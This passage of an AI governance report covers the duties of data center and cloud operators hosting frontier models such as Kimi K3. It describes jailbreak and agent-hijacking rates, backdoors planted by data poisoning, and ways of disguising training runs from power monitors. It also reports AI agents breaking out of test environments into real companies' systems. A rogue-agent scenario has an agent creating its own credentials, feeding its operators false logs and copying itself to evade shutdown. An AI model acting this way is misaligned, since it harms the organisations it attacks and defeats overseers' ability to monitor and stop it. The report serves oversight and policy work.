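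The same model can therefore come with different assurances. Foundry, for example, lists Kimi K2.5 twice. In the first entry, Microsoft's *Kimi-K2.5*, Microsoft itself sells and manages the model. In the second, Microsoft's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Fireworks serves it under preview terms, and the customer is responsible for judging whether the data sharing between the two companies is appropriate. According to TechNode, Fireworks supplies the software and computing capacity that run K3, while Microsoft handles billing, identity and governance. A legal duty would have to specify which of the two companies must check the model, or each might assume that the other had done it.

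When Amazon began offering DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, it recommended that customers add Guardrails, its optional filtering product. Amazon now reportedly filters the Kimi models on Bedrock automatically.

### The official evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. Between those dates, two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint preliminary assessment of K3's hacking skills.

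UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model tries to turn each one into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches, up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The other test, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts at it, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

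The table shows the results. The American average on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% on average |
| Arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
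| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 did better than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, which scored 24 percent on ExploitBench and on average reached step 11 in the simulated network. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

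The comparison with American models is of limited use to an operator. *Red Lines*, a Center for a New American Security report (Remler, 2026), argues that governments should measure Chinese models' absolute capabilities, because a large American lead doesn't protect anyone from a model that can already carry out an attack. By that standard, the findings that matter are the one complete attack and the weak safeguards. They are a good reason to add a filter against hacking but a weaker reason to refuse to offer K3, since four closed models on public release had already completed the same attack. However, the public versions of the American models have safeguards, which the evaluators switched off for the tests.

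The assessment leaves much for an operator to find out. It covers hacking but not biological weapons or hidden flaws in the model, and the evaluators ran only selected tests because of how K3 was hosted. K3's position on CAISI's common scale for models also has an unusually wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone. On that scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of similar tasks would solve about ten in eleven with 400 more points.

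An evaluation can also go out of date quickly. On 23 October Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The company says it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That may have made the model safer, but K3.1 Pro is better at long programming tasks, and programming skill helps with hacking. It scored 61.2 percent on Moonshot's own benchmark, against K3's 55.95. An operator couldn't rely on the July results to conclude that K3.1 Pro is either safer or more dangerous than K3.

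Other Chinese developers have also advanced quickly. Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, has a newer open-weight model that could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a September report by an American developer that the House committees cite. Only five months earlier, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability.

### Other government evaluations

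President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, CAISI said when it released its DeepSeek study that autumn. The study compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Two of its results are directly relevant to an operator deciding whether to serve a DeepSeek model.

The first concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. With common jailbreaks, a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for comparable American models, according to *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (Fedasiuk, 2026). The other concerns hijacking, in which an AI agent reads an email or web page that contains an attacker's instructions and follows them. Remler notes that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than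 American ones to follow malicious instructions. Hijacking harms the operator's customers, so an operator has a commercial reason to look at that figure even if no law requires it.

Later evaluations have drawn attention mostly for how far Chinese models trail American ones. In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. These results help in judging competition between the two countries, but an operator would learn more if the jailbreak and hijacking tests were repeated on every major model.

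Remler complained in June 2026 that the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models' release. He wants one within 72 hours of every major release. The K3 assessment came seven days after the model's release but still four days before the weights became public, so any company planning to host K3 could have read it first.

### Whether operators can do the testing

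Microsoft and Amazon employ safety researchers, but a smaller host may have a dozen server engineers who know nothing about biological weapons. Requiring every host to test every model would also waste effort, because if twenty companies each ran K3 through the same practice network, all but the first would learn almost nothing new.

Public evaluations resolve most of this objection. Every host downloads the same files and can confirm that its copy is unaltered by comparing a short fingerprint calculated from the data. One good evaluation of the weights can therefore serve all hosts. Each operator would have to read the evaluation, confirm that it covers the right version and act on the results.

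If no government has evaluated a model, hosts could share the cost of a private evaluation. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular hosted its own copy of K3 and tested it on three sets of hacking tasks. Open weights make this possible without the developer's help. The computing can be inexpensive. Ten attempts at The Last Ones use at most a billion tokens, which would cost between $950 and $4,000 at Microsoft's prices for Kimi K2.6 ($0.95 per million input tokens and $4 per million output tokens). K3 may well cost more, but the greater expense is building such tests and paying people who can interpret them.

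An evaluation of the weights doesn't cover the service that an operator builds around them. In an independent audit of K3, Anzen Research found that misaligned and persuasive behaviour varied several-fold between two configurations, and that some refusal scores partly measured the host's filters. Each operator would therefore have to test its own filters. This is much easier than testing for hacking skill, because the operator can send a few hundred known harmful requests and count how many get through. Anzen also found that K3 almost always recognised when it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to how it behaves with ordinary users.

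Neither public nor private tests can rule out a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Fedasiuk cites research in which 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant one in a model with 13 billion weights. A compromised model can pass the standard safety benchmarks, so if a law required operators to certify that a model has no backdoors, nobody could honestly do so.

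A law could reasonably require operators to check for malicious code in the files that come with a model. One set of sample instructions on the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* allows code supplied with the model to run on the host's machine. An engineer can check that code by reading it, which isn't possible with the model's 2.8 trillion weights.

Checks by operators could also make developers less careful. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, a Fast Company Middle East article by one of the researchers involved, describes a mathematical model in which one company develops a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a market. Each decides how much to spend on safety and performance. If a regulator sets a safety minimum for the second company alone, no higher than the level the companies would have reached anyway, the developer may cut its own effort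 by more than the other company adds, leaving the product less safe than with no rule. Suitable minimums for both companies can improve safety, and sometimes leave both better off financially.

Hosting a model differs from adapting one, but the warning still applies. A law that required only the default filters Microsoft already runs would be a weak minimum of this kind. Requiring test results before an operator lists a model would also put some pressure on the developer, at least if it wants income from cloud companies. Moonshot, for example, has sought a share of cloud companies' revenue from K3, according to China Money Network. The House committees report that new licences for Chinese models require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and a cloud company could ask for safety documents in those negotiations.

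### Customers who run the weights themselves

A check by managed services doesn't cover companies that run the weights on their own or rented machines. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. A criminal could also remove the model's refusals and then run the weights.

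Running a very large model still takes money and skill. A criminal who wanted K3 without a filter would have to rent about ten chips and set up the software. A managed service needs no setup. At Microsoft's K2.6 prices, 100 million tokens, the limit for one attempt at The Last Ones, cost between $95 and $400. A good filter on managed services would close the cheapest and easiest route, which should hinder amateurs but would barely slow a skilled gang or a government.

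Fedasiuk replies that although criminals can download attack tools from hidden forums, Google and Amazon shouldn't host those tools. This argument is persuasive for software used mainly for crime, but less so for K3, which is used mostly for ordinary work. For K3, it supports filtering the model more than removing it.

On a managed service, checking the original model doesn't cover versions that customers modify and upload. Microsoft advertises that Foundry customers can use Fireworks to deploy models they have trained further. A customer could retrain K3 to remove its refusals and upload the result, and Microsoft and Fireworks would then be serving a version that neither had checked.

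A customer can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, cite a study in which further training on ordinary, harmless data had this effect. They would regulate companies that modify models only where the changes are likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level and regulation would meaningfully reduce that risk. Automatically testing whether each uploaded version refuses harmful requests, and requiring a filter for those that fail, would put little burden on customers who had made harmless changes.

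### One standard for domestic and foreign models

Some proposals would apply only to foreign models. Remler wants the Department of Commerce to write testing guidelines for American companies that host models from "foreign adversary entities". The tests would cover jailbreaks, hijacking, ideological bias, backdoors and weak protection against misuse, and hosts would publish the results before offering a model. He answers the objection that this would hurt American cloud providers by arguing that customers would lose far more trust in them if they became a channel for espionage or sabotage than if they offered fewer models.

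Fedasiuk proposes that the department set minimum scores on standard safety tests for any model that American clouds distribute. The rule would apply regardless of a model's origin, but he presents it as a way to limit the use of Chinese models in the American market and expects it to exclude many of them.

Other American measures are openly about market share. The Trump administration is considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, to discourage the practice without restricting it (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Reuters, 2026). Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) objects that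 American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread.

China sees such scrutiny as protectionism. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who consider Congress's questions to DoorDash politically driven and warn of higher costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper is hardly neutral, but a safety check that applied only to Chinese models would be easy to mistake for another attempt to protect American developers.

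It could also raise a trade law question. World Trade Organization rules require members to treat foreign services no worse than similar domestic ones in sectors where they have committed to do so, with exceptions that include essential security. It is unclear how those rules apply when an American cloud provider serves a Chinese model without paying its developer.

The one good reason to consider where a model comes from is the risk of a deliberate backdoor. This is a more realistic worry in a Chinese model than in, say, a Canadian one, because Chinese companies have a duty to help their country's intelligence services. Tests can't reliably find backdoors, so a host state might reasonably keep Chinese models out of its power grid or its ministries however well they score. But the developer's nationality is irrelevant to whether a model helps a stranger write an exploit, which a test can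 measure directly.

A rule based on nationality is also hard to apply. The House committees point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. To enforce a foreign-only rule, an operator would have to trace each model back to its original developer, but it can test a model for hacking skill without knowing who trained it.

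A neutral rule could apply to every model above a certain level of ability and accept the same evidence from any developer: a safety report that meets the host state's standard, a public evaluation, or the operator's own tests. American developers covered by California's law must already publish reports when they release new frontier models. If Chinese developers publish less, or their safeguards do worse in tests, the rule will affect them more. They could reduce that effect by publishing reports and strengthening their models' safeguards, which would not help them under a rule based on nationality.

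Outside the United States and China, almost every frontier model is foreign. A regulator in Malaysia might doubt an American government's evaluation of a Chinese model, or a Chinese government's evaluation of an American one. Two governments backed the K3 assessment, but they are close allies. The regulator might trust the results more if Malaysian experts had helped run the tests.

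## Keeping logs and reporting incidents

Tests before launch can't show everything a model will do once people use it, and in case C, where a foreign developer trains on rented chips, there is nothing to test yet. A host state that wants to know what a model did on machines in its territory needs records. Operators can keep four kinds, which reveal very different amounts about the customer.

Assignment records show which customer had which machines, and when. Usage records show how much computation the customer performed, or at least could have performed. Every operator keeps some version of both for billing, although a colocation provider may have only a customer's name, cabinet numbers and a power reading.

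Connection records list the internet addresses a machine exchanged data with, the times and the volumes, but not the content. Cloud providers can log these, and so can a landlord that supplies the network link. Content records are the users' prompts and the model's answers. Among operators, only a managed model service normally sees them. In case A, where a foreign developer runs its own closed model on rented machines, the developer usually keeps these records abroad.

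Heim and colleagues found that providers keep records for as long as the law or their own business requires, with different periods for different data. They tend to keep invoices longest because of tax law, which in Britain generally requires six years. As of 2025, Amazon's cloud by default let customers look up the last 90 days of management activity on their accounts, while Google's kept administrative logs for 400 days. Customers mostly had to switch on and pay for detailed connection logs. Microsoft could store prompts to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days to look for abuse, while Amazon's Bedrock stored none unless the customer asked. Operators may keep internal copies for longer, but they rarely publish how long.

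### Telling training from serving

Heim and colleagues suggest a way for providers to tell training from serving without reading customers' code or data. In their method, the provider first lists the hardware set-ups it rents out that could train a frontier model efficiently, which may be only a few. It then runs known jobs on them and records the power draw, chip use and network traffic. It uses these recordings to set limits by hand or train a classifier. Customers who rent such a set-up declare what they will use it for, and the provider investigates further if the readings don't match the declared use or the classifier is unsure.

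The method works because training tends to make a cluster's power draw fall and rise at regular intervals. About once a second, all the chips stop computing to exchange results, and the whole cluster's power draw falls by roughly 30 percent before rising again, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Serving a finished model normally produces no such rhythm because requests arrive at irregular times.

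The classifiers that Heim and colleagues cited in 2024 had mostly been tested on jobs that nobody was trying to hide. Three studies from 2026 also tested disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors built into Nvidia chips that report power, temperature, memory use and similar figures. Gargiulo and Kulp, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data center.

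| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings | Nine chip sensors, once a second | Current to one chip, 10 million times a second | Facility power, at least twice a second |
| Test material | 1,404 runs on nine types of chip | 930 ordinary and 680 disguised recordings on an H200 | Simulated power traces |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on ordinary jobs | At least 96% of undisguised training detected |
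| Hardest disguised training | 43–87% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | 87% of runs detected within a day |

None of these tests was run on a real frontier cluster. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips at once, and Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate their data because companies do not share measurements of whole facilities. Large runs may be easier to spot than small ones, since the pulse comes from many chips working in sync. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected at least 99.6 percent of the training jobs that used several chips.

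Disguising a training run is also expensive for the developer. The methods Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. In small-scale trials by Kimpson and colleagues, the disguises that worked best against the meter required 93 to 267 percent more computation to train an equally good model. If those figures hold at larger scale, a developer that would otherwise pay $100 million for computing power might have to pay nearly $200 million or more to hide the run.

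Gargiulo and Kulp point out that whoever controls a machine's software can forge the chip's readings or replay old ones, so how far an operator can trust the readings depends on who that is. A tenant that brings its own servers to a colocation building can do this, and so can an operator that wants to deceive a regulator, but an ordinary cloud customer can't because the provider runs the underlying software. A probe on the cable avoids the problem, but someone has to install it and probably watch over it on site.

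A facility meter looks like the most practical tool for colocation, but it would have to be better than the meters most landlords need for billing. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs readings that average over no more than half a second, and a meter that records consumption every fifteen minutes would average out the pulse. A building shared by many tenants would need a separate meter for each large tenant, because the simulation assumed that a single job used 90 percent of the computing load.

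### False alarms

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose a cloud provider checks 1,000 customers who all say they only serve models, and ten of them are secretly training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flags about 3 percent of other jobs as training, so it would flag about 30 honest customers along with those ten, and about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

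A meter that checks every five minutes with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise about three false alarms a day at a facility that never trained anything. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this number by combining results over time and raising an alarm only when enough evidence has built up. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, their method raised three false alarms. That rate is low enough for practical use if real serving resembles their simulation, which they haven't checked against measurements.

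Some legitimate workloads also follow a pattern similar to training. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only process long prompts, and bulk jobs such as running a model on a large set of test questions. A provider could sensibly respond to an alarm by first asking the customer for an explanation, as a bank does with an unusual payment, and tell the regulator only if the explanation doesn't match the records.

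*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and serving could become too similar to distinguish reliably. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, because the model generates many answers and then learns from those that score well.

### Counting operations

An operator can estimate the size of a training run even if it knows nothing else about the model. Suppose a foreign developer rents 10,000 H100 chips for 90 days, enough for at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16-bit numbers. If the chips average 40 percent of their top speed, the total is

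0.4 × 7.8 × 10²⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is about three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little under a third of California's 10²⁶.

The numbers of chips and days come from the invoice and the chips' top speed comes from the manufacturer, but the 40 percent utilization is an assumption. At 30 or 50 percent, the total would be 2.3 or 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations, which doesn't change the legal result. The number format matters more, because an H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. A developer that trained entirely in that format at 40 percent utilization would reach 6 × 10²⁵ operations. At full speed in that format, the chips could perform 1.6 × 10²⁶, so the invoice alone can't rule out that the developer crossed California's threshold.

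A provider can narrow the range with measurements. Heim and colleagues list counters inside chips that record instructions performed, the flow of data to and from memory, and traffic between machines. Power draw is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done.

Even an exact total is only an upper limit on the computation any one model received at that provider. The developer in the example could have trained four models with less than 10²⁵ FLOP each. It could also have moved a half-trained model to another provider to continue training. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of computation as well as the total. A customer that leaves after a month may stay below the threshold at every provider, but a provider can still tell from the number of chips it used that month that it was working on something very large.

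Neither threshold helps with a model that the operator only serves, because both measure the computation used in training, and serving a model adds nothing to that total. Ten GB300 chips running a copy of Kimi K3, which can already attack a small company's network, would need more than two years at full speed to perform 10²⁵ operations. An operator that reported customers by total operations would miss that copy. As with Egan and Heim's threshold, it would also flag companies that only serve harmless models on thousands of chips.

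Usage records are still somewhat useful for serving, because they suggest how many copies of a model were running and how fast. After an incident, investigators would want to know whether they were looking for ten agents or ten thousand. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds no comprehensive framework yet for governing the computation used in serving. A regulator who wants to know what a model did will also usually need connection or content records.

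### Reporting deadlines

Several laws already require companies to report incidents. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, sets out the deadlines for developers. Operators have separate deadlines under cybersecurity law.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
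| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Model providers that signed it | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU's NIS2 directive | Operator | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
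| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced | Operator | First notice within 24 hours, full notice within 72 hours |

The EU code also requires updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Providers that haven't signed the code must still report serious incidents without undue delay under the AI Act.

Operators must report incidents faster than most developers, but their duty mainly covers attacks on their own services. Developers must report harm that their models cause, but the time limit starts only when they find out about it. An event that the operator sees first may therefore go unreported, because the operator may have no duty to report it and the developer may not know about it.

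Suppose a data center in Ireland rents chips to a developer in Asia that sells its model in Europe. On 1 March, the operator notices that the rented machines are breaking into a logistics company's network. Nobody has attacked the operator, so NIS2 probably doesn't require it to report the attack. The operator emails the developer, and the message reaches the right person on 10 March. If the event counts as a serious cybersecurity breach and the developer follows the EU code, the developer's report is due on 15 March, two weeks after the operator saw the attack.

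In case B, the delay could last indefinitely, because the developer can't see the operator's copy of the model and may never learn of the incident. The deadlines for developers also don't apply to an operator that isn't the model's provider.

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act partly fills the gap. It requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. If the machines in Ireland were attacking a hospital, the operator might well have to report it. An attack on the logistics company probably wouldn't qualify, and neither would a theft of credentials that might enable something worse later.

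A host state could extend this duty to any serious attack that the operator sees coming from an AI customer's machines, with reports going to the authority that already receives them under NIS2. The operator would have 72 hours to report what it observed, and would tell the customer at the same time unless the police objected. It wouldn't have to determine which model was responsible or whether the event met the definition of a "critical safety incident". Because operators would only have to report attacks they notice, they would have an incentive not to look, so the state would also have to require a minimum level of connection logging.

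### What the hosts knew in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic disclosed three similar cases that month. These incidents are the best public evidence so far on whose records reveal such an event, though OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and cooperated with the companies affected.

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had informed law enforcement, recorded more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, and used AI tools to reconstruct the events in hours instead of days. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its side on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. It announced the connection on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

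The cloud company Modal was a host in this incident. According to a timeline by Hugging Face, the agents used an application on Modal's infrastructure as a launchpad. Modal replied that the application belonged to a customer, who had left it open to anyone on the internet, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform or affected other customers. It gave the same account in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

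Modal also pointed out that it offers customers monitoring and network controls. It didn't say in its response whether it had noticed the activity itself, what connection records it had, or whether it had reported anything to an authority. Under most of the rules in the table, it would have had little reason to report, because its service had worked as designed. But its records could have been valuable, because Hugging Face could see that an attack came from a machine at Modal, while Modal was better placed to see who had been connecting to that machine, if it kept a log.

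After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed records of 141,006 past test runs and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Although Hugging Face detected the intrusion it suffered, victims can't always be relied on to do so.

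The logs that revealed these cases were transcripts of what the models had written and done. Anthropic had these content records, but an infrastructure cloud would not. Anthropic names Irregular, which provided the test environment, but no data center operator. OpenAI's announcement doesn't name the operator of its test machines either, and neither developer says a host noticed anything.

A host's connection records might have revealed one of Anthropic's cases, in which the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet. The other two cases probably produced much less unusual traffic. An operator would also have to know that a test was supposed to stay inside a closed network, because a hacking test is meant to resemble an attack. If the developer told the operator which machines should have no internet access, the operator could raise an alarm at any outside connection without judging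 whether the traffic was malicious.

The cases also show how long operators need to keep logs. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the company identified all three incidents on 24 July, 85 to 114 days after the first. Keeping logs for 90 days might not have preserved the start of that first incident, but keeping them for a year would have been ample.

SB 53 may not have required a report on any of these events. No deaths or injuries are known, and CSIS notes that American frontier laws reserve "catastrophic risk" for harm on the scale of dozens of deaths or $1 billion in damage. SB 53 also covers models that deceptively subvert their developer's controls, but it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke deception. The tests in these events measured hacking skill, so a court would have to decide whether the agents had deceived anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic still published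 their findings within a week of making them. If a foreign developer did not disclose an incident, the host's records might be the only ones the state could obtain.

### Confidentiality and records the customer can't alter

A customer that controls a machine can delete or rewrite the logs on it, and so can an AI agent that has taken the machine over. Neither can normally reach the operator's billing system or the logs on its network equipment. Investigators can therefore use the operator's records to check a developer's account of an incident, which is the strongest reason to have the operator keep them. This reason is weaker if the operator has a financial interest in the developer's success.

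Assignment and usage records intrude least on privacy. They can reveal a developer's business plans but contain little about individuals. Under Heim and colleagues' scheme, the operator would hand over details only for an investigation or court case.

Finer measurements can reveal more than a regulator intends to collect. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers recovered parts of a model from a chip's physical signals, and other research that reconstructed users' text from a model's internal activity. A probe that takes 10 million readings a second might therefore threaten the confidentiality it is meant to preserve, while a meter that takes two readings a second for the whole building is much safer in this respect.

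Connection records raise data protection questions when members of the public use a model. The EU's Court of Justice has held that IP addresses can be personal data. EU law allows companies to keep such data to meet a legal duty, but the duty must be proportionate. In 2014 the court struck down a directive that required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years.

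A rule for AI operators could be much narrower. Like SB 1047, it could cover only the IP addresses that customers training very large models used to manage the machines. A state could also require operators to keep records of large AI clusters' outgoing connections for a year. The state would then learn which outside systems a model had contacted, and the records could leave out the addresses of people who only asked the model a question.

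Prompts and answers are the most useful records for investigating misuse, but also the most intrusive, because they can include questions about illness, debt and divorce. Once a company stores them, courts can demand them for other purposes. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because news organisations suing the company wanted them as evidence. A law requiring every managed model service to keep all prompts for years would create many more such archives.

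A more proportionate approach would be for a service to keep only the exchanges its safety filters flag, and to preserve others when an authority asks about a specific customer. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already requires member states to be able to order rapid preservation of computer data for up to 90 days at a time. Such an order can't recover data the operator has already deleted, so it works only if someone notices the incident soon enough.

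## Being able to shut a model down

Stopping an AI agent that is breaking into other people's systems requires someone with the technical ability to shut it down, someone with the authority to order the shutdown, and a duty to obey on whoever receives the order. Existing law often provides only one of these. The European Commission can order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3 from the EU market, but Moonshot can't switch off the copies that other companies run. Amazon can stop serving K3 on Bedrock, but no American law sets out an emergency procedure for ordering it to do so. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to keep the ability to shut customers down, but it wouldn't have given anyone emergency authority to order them to use it.

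### Four ways to stop a model

Suppose an AI agent runs on ten chips in a 20-megawatt data center. The agent's owner rents 200 chips from a cloud provider, which leases two megawatts of the building's capacity from a colocation landlord.

The narrowest way to stop the agent is to end its workload and leave the owner's other software running. A managed model service can do this itself, but a cloud provider can only switch off particular machines.

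The cloud provider can also suspend all of the customer's services, and it only needs to know which customer owns the agent to do this. The suspension stops all 200 chips, which draw about 400 kilowatts, and locks the customer out of its storage and accounts.

Disconnecting the facility from the internet leaves the machines running but keeps the agent from reaching anyone outside. It also cuts off every other tenant, and it works only if someone finds all the cables, since large tenants often buy links from several carriers.

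Cutting the building's power stops 20 megawatts of equipment, a thousand times what the agent uses. It requires no knowledge of the software, but it can be slow. When a fire broke out at OVHcloud's data centers in Strasbourg in March 2021, the site had no general cut-off switch. According to the local fire service, cutting the power took about three hours, although nobody disputed the firefighters' authority.

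### Six steps, and who takes them

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper published in October, asked whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI system by cutting its electricity. They arranged the possible responses as a ladder, with the costliest and least precise at the end:

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
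|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect it from networks voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
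| 5. Force network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation operator | Many companies have to act, one missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses machines abroad |

In the paper's main example, a mid-sized firm licenses the weights of a closed frontier model, fine-tunes them for commercial hacking work and runs the agent on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The developer's licence restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no control over the agent or the machines it runs on. Over several weeks, the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's account and extracts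 payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

Using a foreign licensed model would make little difference, because even a domestic developer couldn't stop this agent. The firm could, but doesn't know there is a problem. That leaves the landlord as the nearest company able to act. It knows which cabinets the firm leases and can cut their power, but someone outside would have to tell it about the attack.

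Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the firms involved didn't act voluntarily, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power fast enough. According to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), American grid rules make no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. Realistically, officials would have to go to court, and the AI agent might copy itself to another site while they waited for an order.

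Courts have ordered hosts to act before. In March 2011 US marshals and Microsoft staff seized servers that controlled the Rustock network of infected computers from five hosting companies in seven cities. Nobody knew who ran the network, so the court order was directed at the hosts, and a host state might do the same when a foreign developer doesn't respond. The seizure came about five weeks after Microsoft filed its suit under seal. An American court can issue a temporary order within hours in an emergency, but a company can delay the process by objecting. In February 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to help unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple fought it for nearly six weeks, until the FBI got into the phone another way.

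The Brown paper covers only American law, and some host states can act faster. During a power shortage in January 2022, Kazakhstan's national grid operator cut off cryptocurrency miners for about a week. A government that controls the grid company might do the same to a data center running a dangerous model, even if no law provided for it.

The paper also limits its claims to agents that can't quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. If an agent can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order, cutting the power probably won't work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible, and recommends investing immediately in resilience to the impossible ones. A shutdown duty on operators could help only with the costly incidents, and only if someone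 could locate the machines.

### Why the grid is the wrong place to cut

Data centers have batteries and generators to keep them running when the grid fails. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which this backup power worked. The area around Northern Virginia has had several very large events of this kind. In summer 2024, 60 data centers there suddenly left the grid and switched to their own generators, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025). Their equipment had reacted to voltage fluctuations that could have damaged the chips.

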